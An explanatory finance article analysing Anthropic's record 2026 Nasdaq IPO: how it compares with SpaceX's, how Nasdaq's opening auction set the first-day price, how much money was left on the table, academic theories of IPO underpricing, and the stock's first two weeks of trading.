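SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June IPO before its banks sold extra shares. Dina puts the total including those shares at $86.2 billion. If the banks exercised their full 15% option, the total would be $86.25 billion, so the small differences between published totals may be due to rounding.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX | Anthropic's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base offering | $81.34 billion | $75 billion | $6.3 billion |
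| With the option | $93.54 billion | About $86.2 billion | About $7.3 billion |

Anthropic's IPO was about 8% larger than SpaceX's on either measure. It is still the record without the founders' sales, because the company itself raised $79.4 billion in the base offering, more than SpaceX's entire base offering. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) therefore had good reason to call the base offering a record before the banks used their option.

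Some earlier claims to the public-offering record counted the placement, which was a private sale. On 12 November, when Anthropic planned to raise at most $64.4 billion in the base offering, The Straits Times reported that the IPO and the placement together would be bigger than SpaceX's IPO. On the evening of pricing, Dina made a similar comparison by adding the $26 billion placement to a provisional $68 billion for the base offering. On the final figures, the IPO holds the record without the placement.

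Anthropic's base offering of $81.3 billion is smaller than SpaceX's total of $86.2 billion including the option, so comparing those two figures would reverse the result. The record is for money raised in an IPO, unadjusted for inflation, not for valuation.

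## The opening auction and the first day of trading

Anthropic's shares first traded on Nasdaq just before noon on Thursday 19 November, at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price. Within about half an hour they had fallen close to $97, and they closed at $97.17. At the close, investors allotted shares in the IPO were up 17.1%, while those who bought in the first trade were down 12.9%.

### How Nasdaq opens a new stock

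A newly listed stock has no recent trading price to start from, so Nasdaq collects orders for several hours and then holds an opening auction, which matches as many shares as possible at a single price. Nasdaq calls this the "halt cross" because it treats the new stock as halted until the auction takes place. The steps below are from the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2017), in which Nasdaq shortened one of them. Nasdaq still uses the halt cross, and in a 2026 filing reproduced by Bureauify, it proposed using it to restart trading after certain corporate events.

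Brokers can enter orders from 4 a.m. As in the underwriters' order book, some orders have price limits, while others, called market orders, accept any price. As the scheduled time approaches, Nasdaq begins a ten-minute display-only period, when traders can change their orders as they watch the auction develop. Nasdaq publishes the indicative price, at which the current orders would clear, the number of shares matched at that price, and the imbalance, meaning the shares left without a match. It updates these figures every second, according to its fact sheet on the auction.

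A pre-launch period of no fixed length follows, lasting until the underwriters tell Nasdaq that the stock is ready. Nasdaq shows them the price it expects, and they can approve it or keep waiting. If they approve, Nasdaq's system checks that the auction will fill every market order and that the final price is within a band around the expected price, which the underwriters chose beforehand. For example, if they approve $111 with a band of $1 either way and late orders then move the price to $112.50, the auction does not go ahead and the pre-launch period continues.

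The underwriters control when the stock opens. They do not set the opening price, but they can influence it by waiting for more orders.

### An example with five orders

Suppose Nasdaq has received these orders for a new stock with an offer price of $83:

| Order | Shares | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A buys | 400 | Any price |
| B buys | 200 | Up to $110 |
| C buys | 300 | Up to $100 |
| D sells | 200 | $90 or more |
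| E sells | 300 | $110 or more |

At each possible price, the number of shares that can trade is the smaller of the number wanted and the number for sale.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares for sale | Shares that trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| $90 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $100 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $110 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| $112 | 400 | 500 | 400 |

The stock opens at $110, where the most shares trade. A gets all 400 shares, B gets only 100 and C gets none. Both sellers receive $110, although D would have accepted $90. The offer price has no effect on the result, because nobody is willing to sell at $83.

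Suppose another holder, F, offers 500 shares at $100 or more. If F's order arrives before the auction, 700 shares can trade at $100 and only 600 at $110, so the stock opens at $100. If it arrives just after the auction, F sells 100 shares to B at $110 and 300 to C at $100, and still has 100 on offer at $100. The price ends up at $100 in both cases, but in the second, A has paid $110 for shares now worth $100, even though no buyer has become less keen on the company.

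### Why the first trade came around noon

Anthropic did not start trading when the market opened at 9:30 a.m., although Krudy had written early that morning that it would. Under the 2017 rules, an IPO auction cannot take place before 10 a.m. Dario and Daniela Amodei rang the opening bell with their staff, but the ceremony does not start trading in the new stock.

The underwriters decided how long the rest of the wait lasted. They generally wait until the orders they expect have arrived and the indicative price has settled, as Nasdaq explained in the Federal Register notice. That can happen quickly in a small IPO, but Anthropic's was the largest on record and left an unusually large number of investors with fewer shares than they had asked for. The hundreds of institutions that had received none each had to decide whether to buy on the exchange, and at what price, while investors who had received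 shares were deciding whether to sell. This probably explains most of the delay of almost two hours.

Nasdaq handles an ordinary trading halt more mechanically than an IPO. Its fact sheet describes a five-minute display period, which the system extends by a minute at a time if the indicative price is moving too much. In an IPO, the underwriters have to judge whether the price is stable. Anthropic's opening price did not last long, so either the underwriters misjudged its stability or many of the day's sellers had waited to see it before placing their orders.

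### Why the shares opened so far above $83

The company and its banks had chosen $83 as a price at which they could place 1,127 million shares, counting those covered by the underwriters' option. The opening auction had to find a price for far fewer. About $15 billion of stock changed hands in the first minute of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At the opening price, that comes to:

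$15 billion ÷ $111.50 ≈ 135 million shares

This is about an eighth of the number sold at $83, and 1% of the shares outstanding. Much of this volume presumably came from the opening auction, since Nasdaq reports all the shares matched there as one large trade. The most eager buyers will normally pay more for a small number of shares than a company can charge when selling eight times as many.

There were also few sellers, because banks favour investors they expect to hold the stock. Even if most of the reported $500 billion in orders was padding, some investors whose orders the banks had not filled still wanted the stock. Any market orders they placed pushed the opening price higher, because the auction has to fill every such order and the price must rise until enough holders agree to sell.

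The offer price probably also included the usual IPO discount, and traders expected the shares to rise. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the grey market, where people trade a stock before official trading begins, had pointed to a 27% rise. That would have meant an opening price of about $105. News since the previous evening can have added very little. Nasdaq 100 futures, which track the exchange's biggest companies, were up 1.92% early on Thursday, and the same rise in Anthropic's price would have added about $1.60 a share.

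### From $111.50 to $97.17

| New York time, 19 November | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9:30 a.m. | Regular trading began in other stocks |
| Just before noon | Anthropic opened at $111.50 |
| Around midday | The shares had slipped to about $107 |
| About 30 minutes after the opening trade | They were close to $97 |
| 4 p.m. | They closed at $97.17 |
| After the close | They traded at $92.60 |

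The time of the first trade comes from an Associated Press story carried by ABC News and is consistent with the publication time of Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), 12:08 p.m. in New York. Constantin cites Bloomberg data for the midday price. The shares fell below $100 within minutes of opening and then steadied around $97, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).

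The opening price was probably the day's high, or very near it, since Stan puts the largest gain at 34%. By the close, the shares had fallen $14.33 from the opening price, about half of the $28.50 they had gained between the offer and the first trade.

How investors did depended almost entirely on where they had bought. The values below are for $10,000 of stock.

| Purchase | At the close | After hours, at $92.60 |
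| --- | --- | --- |
| Allotted at $83 | $11,707 | $11,157 |
| Bought at the open, at $111.50 | $8,715 | $8,305 |
| Bought around midday, at $107 | $9,081 | $8,654 |

Many individuals could have been in both of the first two rows. A Robinhood customer who asked for 100 shares, received the minimum of one and bought the other 99 at the open would have been up $14.17 on the allocated share and down about $1,419 on the others. If everyone who bought in the first minute paid $111.50 and held until the close, together they lost about $1.9 billion.

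SpaceX had gained almost the same amount on its first day in June, but its exchange buyers did much better.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | $83 | $135 |
| Open, compared with the offer | +34% | +11% |
| Close, compared with the offer | +17% | +19% |
| Close, compared with the open | −12.9% | About +7% |

Constantin's article, published at 12:47 p.m., correctly reported that Anthropic's opening jump was bigger than SpaceX's, but SpaceX's gain over its full first day was slightly larger. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's first minute of trading was worth about twice as much as SpaceX's. Anthropic's auction may have satisfied more of the eager buyers at once, at a high price, while SpaceX's smaller opening jump left more of them to buy during the afternoon.

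### Who could sell, and what the volume measures

Investors who received shares in the IPO could sell from the first trade. They had been allocated 1,127 million shares, about 8% of those outstanding. Lock-up agreements barred most other holders from selling. The founders' sales to the underwriters were not part of Thursday's trading, and the seven companies in the private placement did not receive their stock until the next day.

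This makes the opening auction the best moment for judging how many IPO investors sold. Nobody had yet bought shares on the exchange, so the sellers had to be IPO investors or short sellers, who sell borrowed stock. IPO investors cannot have sold more than the roughly 135 million shares that traded in the first minute, so they still held at least seven-eighths of their allotted shares at that point.

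Volume over a full day is a much poorer guide, because the same share counts again each time somebody resells it. If a fund sells 100 allotted shares to a trader, who sells them to a second trader, who sells them to a pension fund, the day's volume is 300 shares, but the allotted investor sold only 100. On a busy first day, short-term traders can resell shares many times, often within minutes. Suppose the day's volume equals the whole base offering of 980 million shares, and each allotted share that leaves its first owner changes hands five times. The original recipients have then sold only 196 million shares, a fifth of the offering. Volume can therefore be close to the size of an IPO even when most investors have kept their stock.

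### The market on 19 November

Thursday began well for technology stocks, with futures up before dawn and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, later up more than 1%. But the index closed down 2.3%. The S&P 500 also lost more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* (2026). The main US indexes finished at seven-month lows, which Stan, citing The Guardian, attributes to worries about the outlook for AI.

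Futures had already risen by almost 2% some seven hours before Anthropic's first trade, so the opening jump came too late to explain those gains. The strong pricing on Wednesday evening may have contributed to them. Constantin's claim that the debut lifted the wider market in the middle of the day is therefore doubtful.

The opposite worry was that such a large IPO would drag other stocks down. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Dario Amodei in October, warning that the offering could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Funds could, for example, sell other technology stocks to pay for the new one. Investors had a day or two to find about $93.5 billion for their Anthropic shares. But US stocks had lost nearly $2.5 trillion on 5 November alone, so sales on that scale could explain only a small part of the fall.

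Anthropic's shares seem to have done most of their falling while the Nasdaq was still up or had only just begun to turn, so the market's slide is a weak explanation for the early drop. The shares were close to $97 about half an hour after opening and closed at $97.17, although the index lost more than three percentage points between midday and the close. The underwriters were probably not responsible for the stock holding up rather well in the afternoon, because they could still buy shares from Anthropic at $83.

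### Explanations for the early retreat

Analysts quoted on the day mostly discussed the outlook for AI stocks rather than the first half hour of trading. Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth Management told AFP that the debut "may be the breath of fresh air that the tech trade needed", Gulf News reports. The indexes fell that same day, which made this look premature. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, was more guarded, telling reporters that the launch was a critical step in reassuring the market about AI, but "really just the beginning".

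Tangermann describes the fall against a background of investors' worries about the debt and spending behind new data centres, and about the scandal over which Nvidia had lost its chief executive the week before. Gulf News says investors shrugged off the same scandal, but it measures from the $83 offer price, whereas Tangermann measures from the $111.50 open. Both worries were well known before Thursday, so they can't easily explain why buyers paid $111.50 just before noon and $97 half an hour later.

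The mechanics of the auction explain the timing better. The investors willing to pay the most bought in the first trade, and the remaining buyers had lower limits. Investors who had been allotted shares now had a gain of 34%, and even a modest number of them selling would have pushed the price down to those limits, as F's order does in the example. Short-term traders who had bought at the open would have added to the selling when the price failed to rise further. Nobody has published the orders that would confirm this explanation, but it doesn't depend on any news or change of opinion about Anthropic.

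The day before, Ken Fisher, the billionaire founder of Fisher Investments, had told Newsweek that investors should think twice about taking part in the IPO or buying the stock right afterwards, because better chances to buy a company's shares often come long after it goes public. People who bought at the open could have paid less by waiting less than half an hour. But investors who followed his advice and turned down an allotment had missed a 17% gain as of Thursday's close.

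The selling resumed after hours, and the shares fell another 4.7% to $92.60. Asian markets fell by as much as 4% early on Friday.

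## Whether $83 was too low

Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, $14.17 above the IPO price. By the usual measure, that difference cost Anthropic and its founders about $13.9 billion on the base offering. The 17% gain was slightly below the average for US IPOs and a third of the recent average for companies that price above their range. The shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 46% above it by 3 December, so whether $83 looks too low depends on the date chosen.

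### Money left on the table

"Money left on the table" is the first-day closing price minus the offer price, multiplied by the number of shares sold. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compiles the standard US figures. Ritter (2025), in *Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm*, describes it as a transfer of wealth from the company's stockholders to the investors who received shares at the offer price. For Anthropic's base offering, it comes to:

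($97.17 − $83) × 980 million ≈ $13.9 billion

About $13.6 billion of this comes from new shares, and the rest from the founders' shares. The same calculation applies to the shares Anthropic sold through the underwriters' option and the private placement, because it sold those at $83 too. Ritter's definition leaves out the option, however, and a private placement is not part of an IPO. The share counts are from Anthropic's announcements.

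| Sale | Shares | Shares × $14.17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New shares in the base offering | 956.4 million | $13.55 billion |
| Founders' shares | 23.6 million | $0.34 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147.0 million | $2.08 billion |
| Private placement | 313.3 million | $4.44 billion |
| Total | 1,440.3 million | $20.41 billion |

Without the founders' shares, the total is almost exactly $20 billion. Tully reported that Ritter estimated Anthropic gave up the same amount, so Ritter's estimate apparently includes the option and the placement.

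The seven companies in the placement had agreed to spend $26 billion whatever the share price, so a higher price would not have raised more cash for Anthropic from them. At $97.17 they would have received 267.6 million shares instead of 313.3 million. The placement's $4.4 billion is the value of the extra 45.7 million shares, a cost the other stockholders bore through dilution. The four items together equal about 1.6% of the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares at the close.

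Using the opening price of $111.50 doubles the figure for the base offering:

($111.50 − $83) × 980 million ≈ $27.9 billion

This is a poor measure of what Anthropic could have raised, because only about 135 million shares traded in the first minute. The closing price of $97.17 is a better guide, but it does not show that Anthropic could have sold every share at that price.

Suppose a company has to sell 100 shares. Investors would pay up to $112 for 30 of them, up to $97 for another 40 and up to $83 for the last 30. To sell them all, the company has to charge $83, which raises $8,300. If the buyers who would pay only $83 don't resell immediately, perhaps because their banks discourage it, the shares may trade at $97 the next day. The formula then puts the money left on the table at $1,400. But at $97 the company would have sold only 70 shares and raised $6,790, so it could not have raised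 the extra $1,400.

Even so, Anthropic could probably have sold a large part of the offering for more than $83. Investors who kept their allotted shares at the close passed up $97.17 a share, which suggests they were willing to own them at that price. More than half of the institutions that placed orders received no shares, and some of them would presumably have paid more than $83. The size of the part that could have sold for more depends on the price limits in the order book, which the banks have not published.

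### The first-day gain compared with other IPOs

*Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) covers 9,343 US IPOs from 1980 to 2025. The two rows on price ranges use a slightly different sample, which includes banks.

| US IPOs | Average first-day gain |
| --- | --- |
| All, 1980–2025 | 19.0% |
| All, 2025 only | 29.3% |
| Technology companies, 1980–2025 | 31.2% |
| Companies with annual sales of at least $500 million, 2001–2025 | 13.3% |
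| Priced within the range, 2020–2025 | 21% |
| Priced above the range, 2020–2025 | 51% |
| Anthropic | 17.1% |

A few very large gains pull these averages up. The median first-day gain since 1980 is only 7.0%, so Anthropic's shares rose much more than a typical company's. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day. Relative to the index, Anthropic's shares gained about 19%, the same as the long-run average.

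Anthropic's first-day gain was somewhat larger than the average for companies with high sales, but far smaller than the average for companies that priced above their range. Most companies in both groups were much smaller than Anthropic, so neither average is a close comparison.

The 90 US IPOs of 2025 in Ritter's sample left a total of $13.1 billion on the table, less than Anthropic left in its base offering alone. Anthropic's figure was so high mostly because of the company's size. Snowflake's shares rose 112% on their first day in 2020, but its base offering raised only about $3.4 billion, so it left about $3.75 billion on the table.

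Few IPOs are comparable in size to Anthropic's. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026) lists the amounts raised by the three largest before it.

| Company | Raised | First-day gain | Left on the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $81.3 billion | 17% | $13.9 billion |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $75.0 billion | 19% | $14.4 billion |
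| Saudi Aramco, 2019 | $25.6 billion | 10% | $2.6 billion |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $21.8 billion | 38% | $8.3 billion |

Saudi Aramco's shares rose 10%, the most the Saudi exchange allowed in a day, so they might have risen further without the limit. The SpaceX row uses the closing price of $160.95 from Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) gives $160.75, which would lower the amount left on the table by about $0.1 billion.

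SpaceX left slightly more money on the table than Anthropic did, despite raising less. SpaceX also left more when the underwriters' option is included. The Executive Brief's *SpaceX’s IPO left $16.7B on the table* reports Ritter's estimate of $16.7 billion for SpaceX on that basis, and the equivalent for Anthropic is $16.0 billion. Anthropic's total is higher only if the private placement is counted.

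### Why companies accept a low price

An average first-day gain of 19% over 46 years is too large and persistent to come from random pricing errors. Economists have proposed several explanations, and four papers from 1986 to 2002 are the usual starting points.

Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) assumes two kinds of investors. Informed investors know what a company is worth and order shares only when the offer price is lower. Uninformed investors can't tell good IPOs from bad ones, so they order shares in both. They receive all the shares they order in the bad IPOs but few in the good ones, because informed investors order those too.

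Suppose the shares in half of all IPOs turn out to be worth $12 and those in the other half $8. An uninformed investor orders 100 shares in one IPO of each kind, and receives 25 of the $12 shares and all 100 of the $8 shares.

| Offer price | Gain on 25 good shares | Loss on 100 bad shares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10.00 | $50 | $200 | −$150 |
| $8.80 | $80 | $80 | $0 |

The average share is worth $10, but the investor breaks even only at $8.80. If banks charged $10, uninformed investors would keep losing money and eventually stop buying.

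In Rock's model, the price is fixed before any orders arrive, so the model makes no special prediction for a company that raises its price. It predicts that uninformed investors will get an unusually small part of their orders when an IPO is a good buy. Anthropic's sale to individuals is a rough test, since they are the most likely to be uninformed. If they received the full 20% set aside for them, the banks filled about a sixth of their orders, much the same proportion as for institutions overall. In that case, individuals were not crowded out in the way Rock describes. But the model describes averages over many IPOs, so one exception is only weak evidence against it.

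Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt's *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989) is closer to how US banks run an IPO. Banks want large investors to say what they think the shares are worth. But an investor who shows strong demand may cause the bank to raise the price, so investors have a reason to understate their interest. Banks overcome this by giving more shares to the investors who reveal strong demand, at a price that is still somewhat too low.

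For example, suppose a fund privately thinks a share is worth $100. If it pretends to be only mildly interested, it will get 1 million shares at $80 and expect to gain $20 million. If it tells the truth and the bank charges $100, it will gain nothing. The bank has to make telling the truth at least as profitable, and it can do that by selling the fund 2 million shares at $90. The fund still gains $20 million, and the company gets $10 more per share than if the fund had hidden its interest.

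This theory predicts that IPOs priced above the range will rise the most, because those are the ones in which investors revealed good news. Anthropic's shares rose after the company raised the price. The banks also concentrated the shares among fewer than 600 institutions, which is consistent with rewarding useful investors, though what those institutions told the banks isn't public. In the example, the bank could also have offered the fund 4 million shares at $95. If the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's IPO, very large allotments may have let its banks offer a smaller discount than usual.

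Kathleen Hanley's *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993) tested this prediction on IPOs from the 1980s and found that those priced above their range had the largest first-day gains. Banks raise the price when demand is strong, but not by enough to eliminate the gain. Ritter's figures for 1980 to 2025 have the same pattern. IPOs priced below their range gained 3% on average, those within it 12% and those above it 50%.

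Anthropic's price also adjusted only partly. The midpoint of its range was $74, and the first-day close was $23.17 higher. The offer price covered $9 of that difference:

($83 − $74) ÷ ($97.17 − $74) ≈ 39%

The direction of the gain fits Hanley's finding, but the gain was small for an IPO priced above its range. One likely reason is that Anthropic also responded to demand by selling 155 million more shares, which a comparison of prices doesn't include. Another is that $83 was only 6% above the top of the range, while some companies in the above-range group raised their price much further.

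Anyone familiar with this record could have expected the shares to rise once Anthropic priced them above its range. On the morning of the debut, *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment* (Nolan, 2026) cited reports that they might jump 20% or more. The company and its banks surely knew this history when they chose $83, so it is harder to explain why they were willing to forgo the money.

Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter argue in *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002) that a company's owners compare the outcome with what they had expected. When the price is set above the range and the shares then jump, the owners learn at the same time that they have lost money on the shares sold and that they are much richer than they thought. The good news outweighs the bad, so they don't bargain hard for a higher price.

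The figures for Anthropic's founders fit this explanation well. Each kept about 237 million shares, so if they had expected $74 a share, the first-day close made each of them about $5.5 billion richer than expected. The low offer price cost each founder about $48 million on the shares they sold and roughly $400 million through dilution, counting the option and the placement. The unexpected gain was about twelve times the loss. There is no public evidence, though, that the founders thought this way.

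The banks may have their own reasons to underprice. Fortune argued in June that investors who received cheap SpaceX shares might reward the banks with lucrative trades, known as "soft dollars". By Anthropic's first close, investors had gained about $16 billion on paper from shares in the base offering and the option. If they returned a hypothetical 5% of that in trading commissions, the banks would earn $800 million, more than their $550 million fee. Some of these investors may have lost their gains before they could return any of the money.

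Loughran and Ritter (2004) also discuss Ljungqvist and Wilhelm's idea that managers accepted underpricing in the 1999–2000 bubble because their incentives had changed. Anthropic's founders had only a modest incentive to fight for a higher price. An extra dollar per share would have brought each of them about $3.4 million on the shares they sold, compared with a remaining stake worth almost $20 billion.

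Benveniste and Spindt's theory fits Anthropic's IPO better than Rock's, and Loughran and Ritter's theory helps explain why nobody insisted on a higher price. But Ritter (2011), in *Equilibrium in the IPO Market*, doubts that theories based on what investors know can explain underpricing as large as the US average. He puts more weight on the structure of the underwriting business and on what the banks want.

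### Trading after the first day

The stock changed direction sharply after Thanksgiving. Prices marked "about" in the table come from reported percentage changes. The last column shows the money left on the table, calculated from each day's close.

| Date in 2026 | Closing price | Compared with $83 | Gap on 980 million shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% | $13.9 billion |
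| 20 November | $88.91 | +7% | $5.8 billion |
| 23 November | about $87.60 | +6% | $4.5 billion |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −1% | −$1.1 billion |
| 27 November | about $91.80 | +11% | $8.6 billion |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28% | $23.0 billion |
| 2 December | about $111.80 | +35% | $28.2 billion |
| 3 December | about $121 | +46% | $37.2 billion |

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the closing price for 24 November and a low of $75.61 that day. It puts the first day's high at $115.10, so the shares rose slightly above their opening price before they fell.

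Part of the early decline came from the wider market. The S&P 500 and the Dow ended the week of the IPO in a correction, at least 10% below their peaks, and Nvidia had its worst week since 2008, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Rising interest rates added to worries about the cost of computing infrastructure.

That does not explain why Anthropic's shares fell by about 1.5% on Monday 23 November. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive that day, its shares rose nearly 30%, and other AI stocks rallied with it. On Tuesday Anthropic's shares dropped another 6.5%, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). At the day's low, the outstanding shares were worth $999.5 billion.

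The cause of Tuesday's fall was not clear at the time, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Dan Ives, the analyst who had favoured a cautious price range, said investors were adding risk to "other names", which suggests that some had moved money from Anthropic into the recovering chip stocks. By noon, options traders had traded almost 500,000 contracts, some betting on a further fall and others on a rebound. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, cites an analyst who called the decline "the real price discovery", while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, none of which had underwritten the IPO, remained positive.

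The shares fell to $73.85 later that week, 11% below the offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which summarises several news reports. They recovered before the close. From 25 November the stock rose in every session, and 4 December was on course to be the seventh straight gain, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). The lowest close of the period was therefore $81.91 on 24 November, 1.3% below the offer price.

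Index funds probably contributed to the rebound. They hold the stocks in an index, so they have to buy a company's shares when it joins, more or less regardless of price. The research firm Intropic estimated that by the end of the year these funds could buy up to 30% of the shares sold in the IPO, BNN Bloomberg reports. That would be about 340 million of the 1,127 million shares. The index provider MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November, and the stock rose about 16% that day. Other investors may have bought beforehand in the hope of selling to the funds.

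Index buying can't easily account for the whole recovery, because the shares kept rising after the MSCI date. They gained 8.3% on 3 December to another record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) links that day's trading to news about cryptography, including US agencies' view that recent AI advances posed no immediate threat to systems in use. It also gives a "closing" price of $119.68, but was published about three hours before the market closed.

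On 4 December the stock reached $124.08 during the session. It was due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, which would require more funds to buy it. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests this could push the price higher.

### What two weeks of trading can show

Anthropic's stock moved by more than 6% in at least five of the nine sessions that followed its first day. At that rate, two or three days of ordinary trading can produce or erase a gap of 17%. Depending on which closing price is used for comparison, IPO buyers paid anywhere from $1.1 billion too much to $37.2 billion too little.

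SpaceX's stock was similarly erratic. It ended its first day 19% above the offer price and its first week 37% above, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026). By mid-November the gain was about 3%. The gap between the base offering's market value and its value at the offer price was $14.4 billion after a day, $27.8 billion after a week and about $2.3 billion after five months.

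Later prices also reflect news that nobody had on 18 November. Anthropic's banks could not have known that Nvidia would bring back Huang five days later or how investors would respond. Less had happened by the first-day close to change what the company was worth, which is a good reason to use that price despite its faults.

The first few days of trading help show how a higher offer price would have held up. At $97.17, IPO investors would have been down 16% at the close on 24 November. At $90, Anthropic would have raised another $6.7 billion from the new shares in the base offering, but the shares would have closed below the offer price on their second day and stayed below it until after Thanksgiving. Some investors might then have sold in alarm and made the fall worse. At the actual price of $83, the shares never closed more than 1.3% below the offer price in those days. The discount gave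 investors about as much protection as they needed, though the banks can hardly have planned it that precisely.

Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, argues that two weeks is the wrong period for judging the IPO. Terrats, who runs a company that builds AI agents on Claude, is optimistic about Anthropic but acknowledges that 11 of the 15 biggest US IPOs since 2006 were below their offer price after a year. If Anthropic's shares are too, Will Hobbs, who called the valuation at $83 too high, will look right.

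Whether Anthropic could have charged more than $83 a share depends on what investors would have paid on 18 November. They would very probably have paid a few dollars more, given the first-day close and the number of institutions that received no shares. The evidence that they would have paid $97 is much weaker, and there is almost none that they would have paid $111.50. A low share price in November 2027 would not prove that $83 was too high, because the company's worth depends on the profits it eventually makes.

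All these prices also come from trading in the small part of the company that was not locked up. If the usual 180-day lock-up applies, many more holders will be free to sell in mid-May 2027.
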